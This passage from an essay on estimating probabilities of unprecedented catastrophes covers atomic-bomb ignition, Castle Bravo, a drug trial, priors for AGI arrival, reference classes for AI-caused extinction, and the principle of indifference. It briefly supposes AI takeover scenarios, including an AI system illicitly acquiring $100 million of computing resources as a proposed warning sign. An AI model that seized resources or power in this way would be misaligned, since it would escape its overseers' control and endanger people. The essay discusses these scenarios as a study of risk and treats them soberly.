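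Some scientists objected that Bethe was stretching existing knowledge too far. He replied that the particles involved would have less energy than those in ordinary laboratory experiments. Physicists had good theories for extrapolating to lower energies, and experiments had always confirmed them. He would have been much more cautious about higher energies, where he expected new phenomena. Colliders are a harder case because physicists build them to explore energies that earlier experiments could not reach.

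Bethe also offered a natural exposure argument. Stars contain the same elements as air and water, at higher temperatures, and these elements do not burn up rapidly there. But he considered this only supplementary evidence, because astronomers' estimates of the temperatures inside stars themselves came from theory.

Understanding a mechanism well can also show how different the world would have to be for a disaster to happen. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory calculated that a nuclear explosion could spread through the oceans if they contained 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and someone set off a bomb of 20 million megatons. The largest bomb ever exploded yielded about 50 megatons.

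### Where did "three in a million" come from?

None of these calculations gave the probability that Compton reportedly used. That figure comes from a magazine article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after talking to him. Later writers have sometimes miscopied it. Horgan, for example, gives one in three million, which is a ninth of Buck's figure.

In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, cited Buck's figure in the *Bulletin* as a reason for concern. Bethe replied that igniting the atmosphere was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", as Inside Science reports. He said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. In the 1991 interview Bethe instead said that Compton had never seen the calculations and was still worried when he spoke to Buck.

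Kent doubts that it was a misunderstanding. The article made Compton look willing to gamble with everyone's lives, and he could easily have corrected it, but Kent knew of no attempt to do so. Bethe dismissed the figure in his reply to Kent. He argued that the analysis by Konopinski and colleagues permits no meaningful statement about probabilities, because the conditions for ignition cannot arise in any plausible way.

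Bethe was right that comparing energy gains and losses doesn't produce a number like three in a million. The calculation only predicts whether the fire spreads. Anyone deciding whether to test the bomb still had to judge how likely the calculation was to be wrong, and "simply impossible" leaves that chance out. Three in a million might have been a reasonable guess, but the physics doesn't support it over a guess a thousand times larger or smaller.

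### What the designers left out

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The yield was 15 megatons. According to Ord and colleagues, the designers had predicted between 4 and 8. A caption that the *Bulletin* added to Bethe (1950), an article on the hydrogen bomb, gives the expected yield as 6. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

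The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. A neutron hitting lithium-6 produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and the designers had allowed for this. They had treated lithium-7 as inert, but the very fast neutrons in the explosion broke it up, which also produced tritium. This reaction accounted for most of the bomb's energy.

Ord and colleagues divide such errors into three kinds. Castle Bravo was a failure of the *model*, since the designers understood the relevant nuclear theory but considered too few reactions. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of *theory*, because nobody in his day knew that radioactivity heats the planet from inside. The loss of a NASA spacecraft at Mars in 1999 was a failure of *calculation*, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

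The reactor programme had surprises too. In September 1944, engineers at Hanford in Washington State started a reactor designed for 250 megawatts, more than 60 times the power of its largest predecessor. Xenon, which forms as uranium splits, absorbed so many neutrons that it crippled the reactor soon after the start. Earlier reactors had run at too low a power to reveal the problem. The engineers solved it by adding more fuel, but according to Reed the reactor did not reach full power until February 1945. Overlooking the xenon was a safe mistake because xenon made the reaction weaker than expected.

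A single bad measurement can also lead a correct theory to a wrong prediction. In January 1941, the German physicist Walther Bothe measured how far neutrons travel in graphite before being absorbed. He got about 35 centimetres instead of about 50, possibly because his graphite contained traces of boron and cadmium, and concluded that graphite would not work in a reactor. The German project turned to heavy water, which was hard to obtain. Fermi built a working graphite reactor less than two years after Bothe's measurement.

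How much an omission matters depends on the margin for error. Castle Bravo released about two and a half times the energy that the *Bulletin* says its designers expected. An error of that size would not change Bethe's conclusion about the atmosphere, where the margin was a factor of 10²⁶. If any bomb could have produced the most extreme temperatures in the 1946 report, the error might have mattered there, because the margin was only a small factor. A forgotten reaction is therefore a much better reason to doubt a bomb's predicted yield than to doubt that the atmosphere is safe.

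### A drug that was safe in monkeys

Castle Bravo's designers relied on an incomplete understanding of the mechanism. The researchers in a 2006 London drug trial had a reassuring record, but a better understanding of the mechanism would have shown that the record did not apply.

On 13 March, six healthy volunteers received TGN1412, an antibody intended to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. Monkeys had tolerated 500 times the dose, relative to body weight, without serious harm. The volunteers began to fall ill within about 90 minutes and had multiple organ failure within a day. All six survived, but one lost parts of his fingers and toes.

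The dose of TGN1412 was cautious by the usual standards. Researchers commonly took the highest dose that had not harmed animals, adjusted it for body size and divided the result by at least ten. This method would have allowed about 1.6 milligrams per kilogram. The volunteers received 0.1, about a sixteenth of that.

The antibody was designed to activate T cells, which help direct the immune response, through a receptor on their surface and without the second signal they normally need. Monkeys looked like a suitable test because their receptor seemed to be the same as the human one. But researchers later found that a group of human T cells that remember past infections carry the receptor, while the corresponding cells in those monkeys do not. The drug could not overstimulate cells that lacked its target, so no dose would have revealed this danger in the monkeys.

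In terms of the transfer conditions, the monkeys received a larger dose but were less vulnerable. The factor of 500 in dose gave no protection because the difference in vulnerability came from the kind of cell affected.

Researchers could have seen that the first dose was high without knowing about these memory cells. Later calculations, based on how tightly the antibody binds to the receptor, suggest that the dose would have occupied about 90 per cent of the receptors. For a drug intended to activate the immune system powerfully, this is close to the maximum effect, which makes it a strange choice for a first dose.

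In 2007, European regulators recommended that researchers also estimate the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect in humans, using evidence such as tests on human cells and how strongly the drug binds to its target. If this method and the older, animal-based one gave different starting doses, the regulators advised normally using the lower. They also advised leaving enough time between the first few volunteers' doses to notice a bad reaction, whereas the London researchers had treated all six volunteers within little more than an hour.

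Researchers later tested the same antibody under another name. They started with a thousandth of the London dose, and at the low doses they used, the volunteers did not have the dangerous immune reaction.

The new rule still depends on an incomplete understanding. A drug may have effects that tests on human cells do not reveal, so the regulators kept the animal studies and the gaps between dosing one volunteer and the next. But the rule can correct for evidence from the wrong species, which multiplying the safety factor by ten could not reliably do.

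### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues express the risk of a flawed argument in a formula. Let X mean that a catastrophe happens and A mean that the argument about its probability is sound. The argument is either sound or unsound, so the total probability of catastrophe is

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applying this to both terms gives

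P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A),

where the vertical line means "given". A safety report can calculate only P(X | A).

Take again a report that puts the risk at one in a billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, we still think a catastrophe very unlikely and give it another 1 in 1,000 chance. Then

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The risk is just over one in a million, which is 1,000 times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If the report had given a risk of 10 per cent, the same doubts would have made almost no difference.

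Long arguments have more places for a mistake. Ord and colleagues counted around 30 steps in the argument by Dar and colleagues that used supernovae to limit the risk from strangelets. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be

1 − 0.9999³⁰ ≈ 0.3 per cent.

The bound was 2 in 100 million over ten years. The chance of error would add less than that only if the probability of a disaster were below about 1 in 150,000 if the argument had failed.

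A rate of 1 in 10,000 per step may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite hospital studies that imply mistakes in 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses, even though lives depend on them. They expected risk analysts to do better, but not by many orders of magnitude, and thought 1 in 1,000 was a reasonable error rate for a simple calculation. Over 30 such calculations, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 3 per cent.

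Ord and colleagues also applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it, and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, then P(X | not A) × P(not A) must be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought nobody should assume such a low figure without a substantial argument.

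P(X | not A) is the hardest part of the formula to judge. As with the gap in the lunar evidence, a flaw in an argument for safety does not create a danger, so this probability should reflect all the other evidence about strangelets, including the theoretical case for safety. That case could plausibly bring it well below 0.15 per cent, although it may also contain mistakes.

If a flawed argument puts a risk at one in a billion, the true risk could be much higher, but it can be lower by at most one in a billion. For ordinary probabilities, Ord and colleagues accept that a flawed argument could overstate the risk as easily as understate it.

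Further arguments help if they can fail separately. Ord and colleagues praised the black-hole analysis by Giddings and Mangano because its astronomical evidence is needed only if two theoretical arguments both fail. If three arguments were independent and each had a 1 per cent chance of failing, all three would fail in one case in a million. If they all relied on an assumption that might be wrong, the chance could be nearly 1 per cent.

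Ord and colleagues also recommended checking whether a theory correctly predicts smaller and more common events, having other people repeat the calculations, and appointing a team to argue that the danger is real. The theory behind the Chicago reactor passed the first of these checks with every layer added. The theory of atmospheric ignition was tested less directly, when physicists tried to ignite pure deuterium with an atomic bomb and found it much harder than they had expected in 1942. Deuterium ignites more easily than air, so this difficulty suggests that a bomb is even less likely to ignite the atmosphere by accident.

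### Would this forbid everything?

Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. If even a tiny chance of error is too much when everyone's life is at stake, the formula might seem to prohibit every action.

Ord and colleagues reply that nobody can describe a plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two expected losses cancel out. The losses do not cancel for strangelets, because physicists have described how running a collider might cause a disaster, and nobody has described a similar way for leaving it off to cause one.

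The reply that the unknown dangers of acting and of not acting cancel out works for dropping a pencil, but less well for something entirely new. People have safely dropped pencils countless times, and there is no known mechanism by which dropping one would cause a disaster. The CUORE experiment had no such record, and Sandberg, one of the three who made this reply, was slightly concerned about it. He would have had no reason for concern if the unknown dangers always cancelled out.

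We can still trust some tiny probabilities under the formula. A lottery ticket may have a one in ten million chance of winning, and that figure is credible because the draw is simple and the organisers have run many like it.

Ord and colleagues acknowledge that their own argument might be flawed. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that it is, and that we should then accept a report's figure of one in a billion. If there is a 10 per cent chance that they are right and the risk is one in a million, the combined estimate is

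(0.9 × 10⁻⁹) + (0.1 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 10⁻⁷.

Even someone who thought they were probably wrong should therefore multiply the report's figure by about 100.

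## What prior remains when record and mechanism are both missing?

Ord and colleagues' formula requires a probability of disaster if the safety argument fails. For colliders, physicists could base that probability on other arguments. Someone estimating the speed of AI takeoff has much less to base one on, because no takeoff has happened and researchers only partly understand how one would happen. People have proposed several ways to produce a probability anyway, but each requires an assumption, and sometimes the resulting probability only restates that assumption.

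### Where Laplace's rule comes from

Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of another success after s successes in n trials is (s + 1) / (n + 2).

To see where this comes from, suppose someone drops a marker at a random point on a line one metre long and leaves it there. In each trial, they drop a ball at random on the same line, and the trial succeeds if the ball lands to the left of the marker. If the marker is 30 centimetres from the left end, each ball has a 30 per cent chance of success. The marker was equally likely to land anywhere, so every chance of success was equally likely at the start, as the rule assumes.

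After n balls, the line holds n + 1 objects, including the marker, and they divide it into n + 2 gaps. If we know only the order of the objects, the next ball is equally likely to land in any gap, because it falls in the same random way as everything before it. When s balls have landed to the left of the marker, s + 1 of the gaps are on that side, so the rule gives the next ball a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) of landing there.

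For something that has never happened, s is zero and the chance of another failure is (n + 1) / (n + 2). The chance of m more failures in a row is

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1),

so the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is m / (n + m + 1).

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) here means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Historians of AI usually date the field from a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College. If we count each year since then as a failed attempt at AGI, there have been 70 failures, and the chance of success in the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12 per cent.

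But someone could argue that serious attempts only became possible around 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. That leaves 26 failed years, and the chance rises to 10/37, or about 27 per cent. Moving the start date excludes 44 years of failure and more than doubles the probability, even though the facts about the world are the same.

With no trials, the rule gives a probability of one half. We learn nothing new from this, because one half is the average of all the chances between 0 and 1, which we assumed were equally likely.

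The speed of takeoff is a case of this kind. The rule gives a 50 per cent probability that takeoff will be fast in Bostrom's sense, lasting minutes to days. It also gives 50 per cent each to a moderate and a slow takeoff, so the total is 150 per cent. The arrival date of AGI is different because there are decades of attempts to count, although people can disagree about how to count them.

### A prior for the arrival of AGI

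In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) tried to improve on Laplace's rule as a way to forecast the arrival of AGI. He imagined someone cut off from the world since 1956 who learned each year only how much AI research was going on and that AGI had not arrived, and asked what probability that person should give to AGI by the end of 2036.

By 2020 there had been 64 failed years, so Laplace's rule gave 20 per cent. Davidson thought this too high, because in 1956 the same rule would have given a 50 per cent chance of AGI in the first year and 91 per cent within ten. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that quickly. The result also depended on the arbitrary choice of one year as the length of a trial. With two-year trials, the chance of success in the first decade fell to 83 per cent, and with one-month trials it rose to 99 per cent.

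Laplace's rule starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before the first real trial. Davidson kept the imaginary success but used more imaginary failures. With 299 in total, the chance of AGI in the first year is 1 in 300. He called the result a *semi-informative prior* because it uses general knowledge about how long ambitious research takes but nothing about how close AI is to the goal.

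If the first-year chance is 1 in N, the chance of success in the next m years, after n failed ones, becomes

m / (N + n + m − 1).

For the ten years from 2026, this gives:

| Chance of AGI in the first year | Next ten years, counting from 1956 | Next ten years, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 12% | 27% |
| 1 in 100 | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| 1 in 300 | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.93% | 0.97% |

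In the lower rows, the estimate depends heavily on the first-year chance and hardly at all on the start date. Someone who gave AGI a 1 in 1,000 chance of arriving in the first year already expected a long wait, so 70 years without AGI lower their estimate for the next year only to 1 in 1,070. A very low probability for the coming decade therefore mostly reflects what the person believed before research began, and Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far was not strong evidence for such a low probability.

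Davidson used several reference classes to estimate the first-year chance of AGI. He listed 11 successful efforts in science and technology, which had taken a median of 75 years, and derived a cautious estimate of 1 in 300 and an optimistic one of 1 in 50. He also considered how often mathematicians solve notable open conjectures, which is about 1 in 170 each year. Inventions that transform work and society are so rare that he put an upper limit of 1 in 130 on the chance of AGI. He thought all these arguments were fairly weak, but settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central figure.

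Davidson also had to decide how readily the estimate should change. Suppose the first-year chance is 1 in 100 and 50 years then pass without success. Starting from one imaginary success and 99 imaginary failures, the estimate falls to 1 in 150. Starting from ten imaginary successes and 990 failures, it falls only to 1 in 105, because 50 real failures add little to 990 imaginary ones. With no data to settle this, he preferred a value between half an imaginary success and one because the resulting changes seemed reasonable to him.

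Calendar years may be the wrong thing to count, since much more research happens in some years than in others. Someone could also start counting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, that would cut Davidson's figure for 2036 from 4.2 per cent to 0.22 per cent. When he weighted each year by its technological progress, which was far smaller in ancient times, the figure rose to about 3 per cent.

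Davidson also counted percentage increases in the total years researchers had worked on AI, or in the computing power used to develop the largest systems, as trials. He expected both to grow quickly, so the years before 2036 would contain unusually many trials. His central estimate rose from 4 per cent with calendar years to 8 per cent with researcher-years and 15 per cent with computing power.

He then combined the three methods, using intuition to set the weights: 30 per cent for each method and 10 per cent for the possibility that nobody can ever build AGI. This gave an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. Other choices he found plausible gave anything from 1 to 18 per cent.

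One objection to treating research as a series of trials with a fixed chance of success is that each advance can make the next more likely, much as each added layer brought the first reactor closer to a chain reaction. AGI might therefore be nearly impossible for decades and then quite likely within a few years.

Davidson tested models in which researchers had to complete several steps in order. These models gave a much lower chance of success at first, but after a few decades they agreed with his simpler model to within a factor of two. Someone who has no idea how many steps remain has to allow that there may be only one. Davidson admitted that this defence of the simpler model was not conclusive.

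His defence also applies only to the person cut off since 1956. Anyone who has watched AI since 2021 has evidence about which steps are complete, and Davidson deliberately left such evidence out. He meant his 8 per cent as a starting point for people to adjust, so using it as a forecast now would be a mistake.

### The reference class problem

Davidson's estimates depended on which past efforts he compared with AGI. A similar problem arises for almost any event. A 50-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs to the classes of 50-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners, which all have different death rates. If we narrowed the class to people who resemble him in every respect, he would be its only member.

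Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. It is most obvious for people who define probability as a frequency, since they need a class in which to measure it. Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the other main interpretations of probability cannot escape it. For example, someone who treats probability as a degree of belief still has to decide which of the three death rates should guide their belief about the smoker.

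An insurer with a million customers can compare ways of classifying them and see which predicts deaths best. According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, making many predictions at once eases the problem of choosing a reference class, but statistics alone cannot solve it for an individual case. There will be only one first AI takeoff, so nobody can test reference classes for it this way beforehand.

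Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) shows how widely the answers can vary. He collected reference classes for estimating the chance that AI far more capable than humans would cause human extinction. For each class he calculated several figures for a 50-year period, then averaged them using weights he chose by intuition.

| Reference class | What the figures measure | Range | Weighted average |
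|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Share of other species that die out | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance of human extinction | 0.61% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance of killing eight billion people | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and supernovae | Chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |

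The highest average is more than 1,000 times the lowest. Freitas-Groff combined the classes in different ways and got priors for human extinction by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

Which row we should trust depends on how AI might cause a disaster. The first row is relevant if greater intelligence enabled humans to wipe out other species and would give AI a similar advantage over us. The third is relevant if AI failures resemble faulty brakes or contaminated meat. Choosing between them takes some knowledge of the mechanism, which this section assumes we don't have.

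Within a class, the prior also depends on how finely we divide the history. No invention has caused human extinction, so the figures in the second row come from a variant of Laplace's rule that adds half an imaginary success (an extinction) and half an imaginary failure to the record. After n inventions without an extinction, the chance that the next one causes extinction is 0.5 / (n + 1). The same history gives about 6 per cent if we sort its threatening inventions into seven broad kinds, and 0.6 per cent if we count 81 separate inventions. These results are close to the two ends of Freitas-Groff's range.

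Critics call this kind of argument "reference class tennis", because each side can always answer with another comparison. Freitas-Groff replied that some classes are more plausible than others and that the spread is informative. In particular, his list shows that people who expect a high risk are relying heavily on what humans did to other animals. This seems right, and it helps to know the source of a disagreement, but we can't tell from the list how much weight that comparison deserves.

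A reader in an online discussion of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* worried that the paper would create a false sense of security. Freitas-Groff had listed reasons to doubt each reference class, such as the differences between biological extinction and anything AI might do, and the reader found these reasons overpowering. If the reasons are that strong, they undermine the high figures as well as the low ones.

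### Treating every possibility as equally likely

If no reference class fits, we might use what the economist John Maynard Keynes named the *principle of indifference*, which gives possibilities equal probabilities when we have no reason to favour one over another. Laplace's rule applies this principle to the unknown chance of success.

Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, uses an example from Keynes to explain what goes wrong with the principle of indifference. A man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and we have no idea which. The principle gives France a probability of one third. But if we list the options as France and the British Isles, it gives France one half, even though our knowledge of the man hasn't changed.

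We can treat the most detailed possibilities as equally likely for two tossed coins because we know how people toss coins, as Norton points out in *Problems for Probability*. Two of the four possible results have one head and one tail, so the chance of exactly one head is a half and not a third. But the four results need not be equally likely if the coins are in a collector's display, where one head and one tail may be almost certain because the collector wants to show both sides.

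Many quantities have no most detailed list of possibilities, because we can always divide them further. We could instead spread probability evenly over a range, but the answer then depends on how we measure the quantity. Suppose a glass contains water and wine, and we know only that the ratio of water to wine is between 1/2 and 2. If we spread probability evenly over that ratio, the probability that there is more water than wine is two thirds, because two thirds of the range is above 1. But the ratio of wine to water is also between 1/2 and 2, and if we spread probability evenly over that ratio, the probability is one third. The two descriptions are symmetrical, so we have no reason to prefer either answer.

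An even prior for takeoff also depends on what we spread our belief over. Suppose we know only that takeoff will last between one and ten years. If we spread our belief evenly over the number of years, the chance that it takes less than two is 1/9, or 11 per cent. We could instead use its average speed, the fraction completed per year, which is between one tenth and one. A takeoff of less than two years has a speed above one half, so if we spread our belief evenly over speed, its chance is 0.5/0.9, or 56 per cent. Either prior could be defended as assuming nothing about takeoff, yet the second makes a takeoff of less than two years five times as likely as the first.

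Norton blames the use of probability rather than the principle of indifference. He thinks it is reasonable to believe equally in possibilities that our evidence doesn't distinguish. Someone completely ignorant of where the man comes from should then have the same degree of belief in "France", in "Ireland" and in "France or Ireland". Probabilities can't represent this, because the probability of "France or Ireland" has to be the sum of the other two. He concludes that no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance.

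### One probability or a range?

Someone who accepts this but still wants to use numbers could use *imprecise probability*, which represents belief by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. In the takeoff example, the set might include both ways of spreading belief evenly and the mixtures between them. The chance of a takeoff in less than two years would then range from 11 to 56 per cent.

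The main argument for a range is that a single figure implies knowledge we don't have. The philosopher Brian Weatherson distinguished risk, where we are in a position to give a probability, from uncertainty, where we are not. In a 2005 passage quoted in *indifference principle*, he argued that we naturally start in uncertainty and that moving to risk is "a cognitive achievement". The principle of indifference makes that move too easy, since it immediately gives a probability to anyone who knows nothing.

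Supporters of a single probability might reply that they can show how little we know by also saying how far new evidence would move it, as with the tested and untested coins. But how far it would move depends on the prior they chose, and a range can show the results under several priors.

Even people who refuse to give a figure have to decide which precautions to take. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the risk of disaster is above 1 per cent, anyone who turns it down is acting as though the risk were lower. A range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, such as Freitas-Groff's, doesn't settle that decision without a further rule, such as planning for the worst case or taking an average. But if a precaution is worth taking at any risk above 1 in 100,000, it is justified across the whole range. A range can therefore show whether a particular decision depends on the choice of prior.

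Very wide ranges can also prevent learning. Suppose we start with a range from 10 to 50 per cent, then see evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule moves the range to 25 to 75 per cent. But if we start with everything between 0 and 100 per cent, the range stays the same however much evidence we collect, because it always includes some priors so close to 0 or 1 that the evidence barely moves them.

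Wilcox (2019), in *An Argument for the Principle of Indifference*, makes a related objection to very wide ranges. He argues that our confidence in any one outcome should fall as we learn of more possible outcomes. If a prize is in one of two boxes, for example, we should be more confident that it is in the first than if there were 1,000 boxes. Someone whose range is 0 to 100 per cent in both cases can't express this difference. The argument is persuasive when the possibilities are already divided up, as boxes are, but it helps less with takeoff speeds, which aren't.

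A sensible range of priors has to be narrow enough for evidence to shift it, so whoever sets the range must exclude the more extreme priors and defend that choice. Davidson's bounds of 1 and 18 per cent came from judgement as much as his central estimate of 8 per cent did.

### When the mechanism itself is in dispute

A stronger claim, published in 2026, is that evidence may never narrow the range of estimates for some disasters. In this argument, a probability is *canonical* if people with different reasonable scientific frameworks would reach roughly the same figure from the available evidence. The chance of a giant asteroid impact is canonical because astronomers agree on how asteroids move, and their observations bring the estimates together. But the chance of a disaster caused by AI is not canonical, because people disagree about the mechanism that would produce it.

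Suppose there are two theories of advanced AI. One gives an 80 per cent chance of disaster, the other 2 per cent. Ann is 90 per cent confident in the first theory, so her overall probability of disaster is

(0.9 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.02) ≈ 72 per cent.

Ben is only 10 per cent confident in it, and his probability is about 10 per cent. Now suppose that everything observed before a disaster is equally likely under both theories. Bayes' rule then leaves Ann's and Ben's probabilities unchanged. Another year without a disaster, for example, doesn't change them if both theories predicted a quiet year.

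According to the argument, Ann and Ben may not even agree on how to describe the possibilities. People usually give simple theories a higher prior, but what counts as simple depends on the concepts they start with. A theory of disaster that is brief for someone used to thinking about AI systems that pursue their own goals may need a long explanation for someone used to thinking about institutions. New evidence can also widen their disagreement. If an AI system discovers thousands of security flaws in software, Ann may see a dangerous ability, and Ben may see a way to fix the flaws.

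The disaster is also hard to define. Some people want the probability of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Nobody could ever confirm that loss by observation, because humanity might recover later, however bad things look. Two people might choose different practical tests for it and so estimate the chances of different events. This is a good reason to define the outcome carefully, though it matters less for human extinction.

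One critic replied by imagining intelligent aliens whose planet has never been hit by a meteor. Through their telescopes they see one the size of our Moon heading straight for them. They have no record of such a disaster, but they know enough physics and geology to work out what will happen, so it would be absurd for them to call the probability of extinction unknowable. The critic thought we could likewise learn a great deal about AI from what we already know about algorithms, economics and politics.

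The proponent accepted the example but said that the aliens understood how meteors move and what impacts do, whereas people dispute the mechanism for AI. Both sides therefore agree that an unprecedented event can have a well-supported probability, as the first reactor did, but they disagree about whether today's evidence can distinguish between the rival theories of AI.

Evidence could probably bring Ann and Ben closer together. They would stay apart only if the two theories predicted almost exactly the same observations, and theories that differ so much about the outcome will often differ about something earlier. Suppose Ann and Ben find an observation that both consider three times as likely under the first theory. Ben's confidence in that theory rises from 10 to 25 per cent. After ten such independent observations, both would put the risk of disaster at about 80 per cent. Ten equally strong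 observations favouring the second theory would bring both close to 2 per cent.

The proponent similarly recommends that rival theorists agree in advance on an event that would come before a disaster, and on what seeing it would mean. One suggested event is an AI system illicitly acquiring computing resources worth $100 million. Without prior agreement, each side can interpret the event to suit its theory. Until people find such tests, their estimates will depend heavily on their priors, and a figure like 72 per cent will partly reflect the person who gave it.

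### Inferring safety from ignorance

We shouldn't treat a probability as zero just because we can't estimate it. The blogger Scott Alexander, replying to the economist Tyler Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, uses the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the argument that we have no idea what will happen, so everything will be fine.

Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, argued that nobody can predict the long-term effects of a radical new technology. People at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel age had little idea of what would follow. He recommended "radical agnosticism", which means considering every specific scenario unlikely, including one where AI destroys humanity. He also thought that arguing about AI's future makes people too pessimistic, because it is easier to describe how everything could end than how a complicated future could hold together.

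Alexander considered several ways to conclude from this uncertainty that the risk is low. He asked readers to imagine that astronomers spot a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. He argued that we would have no idea what was going to happen, but we would be foolish not to worry.

AI fits so many reference classes that it has no obvious base rate, while alien starships have no base rate at all. One option is to say that the rate is low because few things have ever threatened to wipe out humanity. Alexander offered two others. Of perhaps 100 major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, none has killed everyone. He also counted about a dozen occasions when a more intelligent species arose from one of our ancestors, and wrote that the older species disappeared each time. A comment in the discussion of Freitas-Groff's list points out that some of these extinctions happened partly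 through interbreeding, which is hardly what people fear from AI.

We might instead list 100 things the aliens could do, such as studying us, selling us something, converting us to their religion or killing everyone, and give each a 1 per cent chance. Alexander replied that anyone could then lower the estimated danger by adding harmless possibilities to the list. Norton described the same problem using France and the British Isles.

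Another of Cowen's arguments doesn't depend on treating the unknown as safe. He thought a long period of American dominance and slow technological change was ending anyway, so there was no "ongoing stasis" to choose instead. In his view, giving up AI would mean losing its benefits, including help against other threats to humanity, and might let China take the lead. He also supported research on making AI behave as people intend, and had funded some of it.

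It is reasonable to compare the dangers of AI with the dangers of stopping it, but the comparison requires forecasts. Cowen expected AI's benefits to considerably outweigh its harms. If nobody can foresee the effects of such a technology, his forecast is as doubtful as the pessimists'. Some predictions may also be easier than he allows. A comment in *Response to Tyler Cowen* notes that engineers can warn that a particular nuclear plant design might melt down, even though nobody can predict how nuclear power will change society in the long run.

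Alexander's own alternative also has a weakness. He wrote that if we are totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", we should give it a probability of 50 per cent. This works only when we compare the statement with its denial. If bloxors could be greeblic, wooden or blue, but only one of these, we can't give each option 50 per cent. For AI, he put the chance of human extinction at 33 per cent after a lot of thought, rather than using this rule. The essay doesn't show how he calculated that figure, so readers can't tell how much of it comes from evidence.

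After earlier false alarms, people can also mistake ignorance for evidence of safety. An episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) describes a doctor who warns a patient not to take 100 milligrams of an experimental drug because nobody knows if it is safe. The patient takes it anyway and is fine. If the patient keeps raising the dose and the doctor keeps objecting, the doctor will look more foolish each time until a dose does harm.

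How much the false alarms should count against the doctor depends on how likely the doctor said harm was. If the doctor gave each of five doses a 5 per cent chance of causing harm, there was a 77 per cent chance that all five would be harmless, so the result does not discredit the doctor. If the doctor said 90 per cent, that chance was only 1 in 100,000, and the patient has good reason to distrust the doctor's warnings. Either way, the smaller doses do not show that the next one is safe.

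### Inferring disaster from ignorance

The opposite mistake is to treat an unknown process as almost certainly fatal. Someone might argue that disaster is nearly certain because nobody knows what goals a very capable AI would have, and most possible goals leave no room for human beings. This argument also relies on counting possibilities, but developers don't pick an AI system's goals at random from everything a mind could want. Training might produce dangerous goals much more or much less often than such a count suggests, and we would have to study training to find out.

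A more modest version gives every imaginable disaster at least a small probability, perhaps 1 per cent, because we can't rule it out. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* disputes the idea that past disasters imply at least a 1 or 5 per cent chance of one that is orders of magnitude larger. We can test such a minimum by applying it consistently. If we gave 200 independent disasters a 1 per cent chance each of happening this century, the chance of at least one would be 87 per cent. Davidson similarly checked his prior for AGI by asking how many other transformative technologies the same reasoning would lead us to expect.

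Even a 1 per cent probability is a substantial claim when billions of lives are at stake, because the expected loss can outweigh almost everything else. *Epistemics*, a post on the blog Reflective Altruism, criticises writers who defend improbable claims by giving them a "nontrivial" probability without much new evidence. The criticism applies equally to anyone who gives the same claim a probability of one in a billion without evidence.

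Comparing many poorly understood risks creates a further bias, known as the *optimizer's curse*. As titotal (2026) explains in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, when estimates contain random errors, the ones at the top of a ranking are likely to be too high. Suppose 90 dangers each have a true chance of 1 in 1,000, but we overestimate a third of them by a factor of ten and underestimate another third by the same factor. The 30 at the top of our list will appear to have a chance of 1 in 100, even though they are no more dangerous than the others. The bias is greatest for the dangers we understand least, since their estimates contain the largest errors.

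## What do analogies say about the speed of AI takeoff?

People who argue about takeoff speed usually rely on analogies rather than Laplace's rule. They compare AI with something better known, such as other technologies, the world economy, the first nuclear reactor or the evolution of the human brain. Some of these comparisons suggest a gradual takeoff and others a sudden one. The weight each deserves depends on whether AI shares the features that made the earlier process gradual or sudden.

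### A slightly worse version comes first

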